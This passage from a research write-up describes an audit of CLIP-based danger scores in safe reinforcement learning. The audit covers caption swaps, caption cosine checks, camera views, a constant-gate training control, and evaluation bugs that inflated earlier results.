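Caption swaps keep the frames fixed and change only the words, so they avoid the problem of defining a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming stored the frame embeddings and replaced the four safe captions with other sentences. The third column of the table gives the average change in similarity before contact, in standard deviations. The last column gives the correlation, within episodes, between similarity to the replacement captions and similarity to the original safe captions.

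| Captions | Example | Change before contact | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 | 1 |
| Original danger | "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 | 0.90 |
| Negated safe | "the racecar is not centered on the track and is not driving safely" | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 | 0.95 |
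| Absurd | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.732 to +0.004 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 | −0.26 |

The negated captions describe a car in trouble, so their similarity to the frames should rise as a contact approaches, but it falls almost exactly as it does for the originals. This result alone proves little about hazards, because CLIP handles negation poorly in general. The absurd captions don't contain "not" and have nothing to do with safety, and their similarity seems to fall too, although the interval just includes zero. Only the captions about other scenes become more similar to the frames.

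The eight original captions show the same pattern individually. Before contact, similarity falls most for "the racecar is off the track and unsafe" (−0.53), even though that caption should be becoming more accurate. Similarity changes less for the two captions that mention a collision without describing the track (−0.26 and −0.08), and both intervals include zero.

Another test keeps all eight captions and divides them into two groups of four in each of the 70 possible ways. Over nine policies, the original division into safe and danger captions gave a deviation of −0.58, the third largest fall (p = 0.043). Two divisions that mixed safe and danger captions gave larger falls, and the average over all 70 was −0.11. The meaning of the groups therefore contributes to the fall, but a similar fall can occur without it.

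The researchers reached this conclusion only on their third attempt. They first tried three random divisions, found almost no effect and concluded that the safe and danger labels were responsible. They then tested all 70 divisions on three policies. The original ranked eighth (p = 0.114), which suggested the opposite. Scoring every division takes little computation once the frames have embeddings, so there is no need to sample only a few.

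Finally, they dropped the grouping and averaged each frame's similarity to all eight captions. This average doesn't distinguish safe from dangerous, yet it fell by 0.42 standard deviations, 73% as far as the margin, which is designed to make that distinction. The 73% compares two separate scores. It is not the share of the margin that comes from the shared scene, because the margin cancels the captions' common direction.

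An audit should also include scores that use no captions. On three policies, the margin fell by 1.10 standard deviations, while four scores that measure how unusual a frame's embedding is either hardly fell or rose. The captions therefore add something to the embeddings. But the density of edges in the image fell by 0.67 standard deviations and the variance of its pixels by 0.53, and neither drop differed significantly from the margin's. Three policies are too few to show that these two scores are as good as the margin, but both take much less computation than CLIP.

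### Measure the captions before scoring any image

The danger score should rise before contact, and with ViT-B/32 it does not. Part of the reason lies in the captions, and anyone can check it before rendering a frame. Let a and b be the average embeddings of the safe and danger captions, scaled to length 1, and let ρ be their cosine similarity. Then

b = ρ a + √(1 − ρ²) e

where e is a vector of length 1 at right angles to a. For a frame with embedding v, the similarity to the danger captions is therefore proportional to

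v · b = ρ (v · a) + √(1 − ρ²) (v · e)

The two labels are "safe driving conditions" and "driving danger or imminent collision". If ρ is close to 1, the danger score mostly repeats the safe score. When v · a falls by x, the danger score rises only if v · e rises by more than ρx/√(1 − ρ²). The third column of the table gives this threshold for x = 1.

| Encoder and captions | Cosine between groups (ρ) | Rise needed in v · e | Change in danger score before contact |
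|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, eight captions | 0.962 | 3.5 | −0.23 (interval includes zero) |
| ViT-L/14, eight captions | 0.913 | 2.2 | +0.84 |
| ViT-B/32, two labels | 0.846 | 1.6 | +0.39 |

In ViT-B/32, the average cosine similarity between a safe caption and a danger caption is 0.883, the same as between two safe captions. With the same encoder and frames, replacing the eight captions with the two labels makes the danger score rise. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that caption separation explains the rise better than model type does.

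The separation does not predict how large the rise will be. The two labels are further apart than ViT-L/14's caption groups, but the danger score rises less than half as much. The two encoders also embed the images differently, so the rows differ in more than their captions. It would help to test ViT-L/14 with the two labels, which have a cosine of 0.817 in that encoder.

A rising danger score doesn't prove that the score detects the hazard either. The rise with ViT-L/14 is stable, since its interval excluded zero in all 200 draws of placebo points. But the researchers ran the caption swaps and regroupings only with ViT-B/32, so the ViT-L/14 score could be rising because an off-course view happens to resemble the danger captions.

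The cosine between the groups is still a useful first check because it takes seconds. If it is near 0.96, rewriting the captions is a better use of time than training an agent.

### Render the same moments from several cameras

Tetteh and Fleming rendered each simulator state through four cameras, so the picture changed but the car's movements and contacts did not. They also tested PointGoal1 and CarButton1, another Safety-Gymnasium task, with captions written for each. In those two tasks, an onset is the moment the robot enters a hazard zone. The table gives the gate's deviation before contact, and an asterisk marks a 95% interval that excludes zero.

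| Environment | Driver's or robot's view | Chase camera | Overhead, near | Overhead, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | −0.45* | −0.14 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| CarButton1 | −0.22* | −0.15* | −0.22* | −0.12 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.58* | −0.36* |

On FormulaOne, only the driver's view shows a clear fall. The researchers predicted the same for the other two tasks before testing them, but were wrong. In PointGoal1, the signal appears only from above. The encoder can matter too. With ViT-L/14, the driver's view still works on FormulaOne, but with the near overhead camera, the gate changes in the opposite direction.

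These two tasks used random policies instead of trained agents, so they are not a perfect comparison with FormulaOne. They still show that a result from one camera or environment can't be relied on to hold for another, so a designer has to repeat the test with the camera and renderer that training will use.

In MetaDrive, VLM-Safe-RL reduced catastrophes on the Hard setting with CLIP scoring the overhead picture. The audit examined scores of the same picture around 416 contact onsets in 600 episodes and found no clear deviation at any of 51 time offsets, though the score did vary from frame to frame. If the score gives no measurable warning of contact, something else probably made the agents safer.

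### Train with a constant in place of the score

To find out whether the agents need the score, Tetteh and Fleming trained PPO-Lagrangian agents on MetaDrive Hard with a reward bonus and changed only the confidence gate that scales the bonus. One group had a gate fixed at 0.85, the gate's average over episodes driven without CLIP. Another group's gate replayed values recorded in a different episode. This mismatched trace varies as smoothly as the real gate and over the same range, but is unrelated to the current frame. Each trained agent drove 200 test episodes.

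| Gate | Training runs | Catastrophe rate | Mean true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score and no bonus | 10 | 0.281 | 142 |
| From the current frame | 10 | 0.192 | 103 |
| Constant | 15 | 0.176 | 91 |
| From another episode | 15 | 0.210 | 110 |

The agents with the constant gate had the lowest catastrophe rate. In the main comparison, which the researchers chose before training, the constant gate lowered the rate by 0.106 relative to no score (p = 0.036). The size of this reduction is uncertain because the experiment was designed to detect differences of at least 0.133, and significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate the effect. No comparison with the mismatched trace was significant.

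The real gate and the constant differed by 0.016 (p = 0.71). The p-value comes from shuffling the training runs between the two groups. If the type of gate made no difference, shuffling would produce a gap of at least 0.016 about 71% of the time. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the real gate is better or worse than the constant.

This comparison doesn't show that the real and constant gates are equally good. It has the same numbers of runs as the main comparison, so a difference would probably also have to be around 0.133 to be detected reliably, which is more than the gain from the constant gate. If the real gate prevented catastrophes in an extra 5% of episodes, this experiment could easily have missed it. Detecting a difference of 0.03 would take roughly 20 times as many runs, because the detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

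Despite this uncertainty, a lower catastrophe rate is not evidence that the real gate detects danger, because the rate can also be lower with a gate that ignores the current frame.

The constant may not remove CLIP's influence completely. If the bonus has the same form as in the September paper, it still contains the safe score for the current frame. The agents would then have received a nearly steady bonus of about 0.05 per step. This fits the earlier suggestion that a steady bonus makes cars less active.

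### Look for faults in the evaluation

Software faults can make any of these comparisons fail. Tetteh and Fleming found four in their setup, which combines Safety-Gymnasium and MetaDrive with OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The last column includes some remedies that go beyond theirs.

| Fault | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test scenarios repeat training ones | MetaDrive scenario 10,007 was identical to scenario 7 | Keep part of the scenario pool out of training |
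| MetaDrive reshuffles traffic at every reset | Two runs of one policy in one scenario differed at all 1,000 steps | Fix the traffic and start a new simulator for each test episode |
| Replays depend on the hardware | Five of five replays matched on the original type of hardware, and none of seven did elsewhere | Record the hardware and reject replays that don't match |
| Logged returns include the bonus | The bonus made up over 99% of the return in nine FormulaOne runs | Report the task return separately |

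Scenarios repeat because the evaluation program picks each one by dividing the requested scenario number by the pool size and taking the remainder. In June, Tetteh and Fleming described this fault and reported that enlarging the pool to 10,000 had fixed it. But their test scenarios were numbered from 10,000 upwards, and 10,000 divided by 10,000 leaves a remainder of 0, so the tests still used scenarios from the training pool. The September paper gives the pool size for that earlier evaluation as 100, which would cause the same problem.

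The June paper's main evidence that the method worked on new roads was a drop in MetaDrive Medium's catastrophe rate from 41% to 26%. With fixed traffic, more test episodes and different trained policies, Tetteh and Fleming found rates of 26% without CLIP and 28% with it. Because these changes were made together, it is unclear which one removed the improvement.

The faulty returns had a similar effect. The June paper presented VLM-Safe-RL as the only method that kept a substantial return on the hardest FormulaOne track while staying within the cost budget in most runs, but almost all of that return came from the bonus.

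The experiment with the constant gate also uses the repeated scenarios. All four groups face the same ones, so comparisons between groups remain fair, but the catastrophe rates would probably be higher on new roads.

### What the audit leaves open

All three papers are preprints by the same two researchers, who designed both the method and the tests. This makes the audit more credible in one respect, because its results contradict their earlier claim. It also means a mistake in their recordings or matching could affect every test, so a replication by another team would be more useful than further runs by the same team.

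The audit covers two versions of CLIP and one generative model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It tested caption swaps only on FormulaOne frames from the driver's position, and training with a constant only on MetaDrive Hard. The FormulaOne policies may also be a poor sample of driving, because none of those tested in September completed a stage of the track. Skilled drivers might make contact in different situations, such as overtaking, where the car still faces the track and similarity might not fall.

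None of these tests covers scores that compare one sentence with another, such as the one Lou and colleagues use on the grid. Their method's recall of 98.0% is some direct evidence that it detects the hazard, but it could still make the same kind of error. "The agent is on lava" and "the agent is on grass" share most of their words, so a score could depend more on the shared wording than on the terrain.

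To adapt a caption swap to this case, the designer keeps the recorded sentences fixed and changes the rule from lava to water. If the score detects the forbidden terrain, the flags should move from the lava steps to the water steps. A rule about something absent from the grid, such as "do not touch the piano", should flag nothing. The complete test on the grid needs about 80 cosines and no training.
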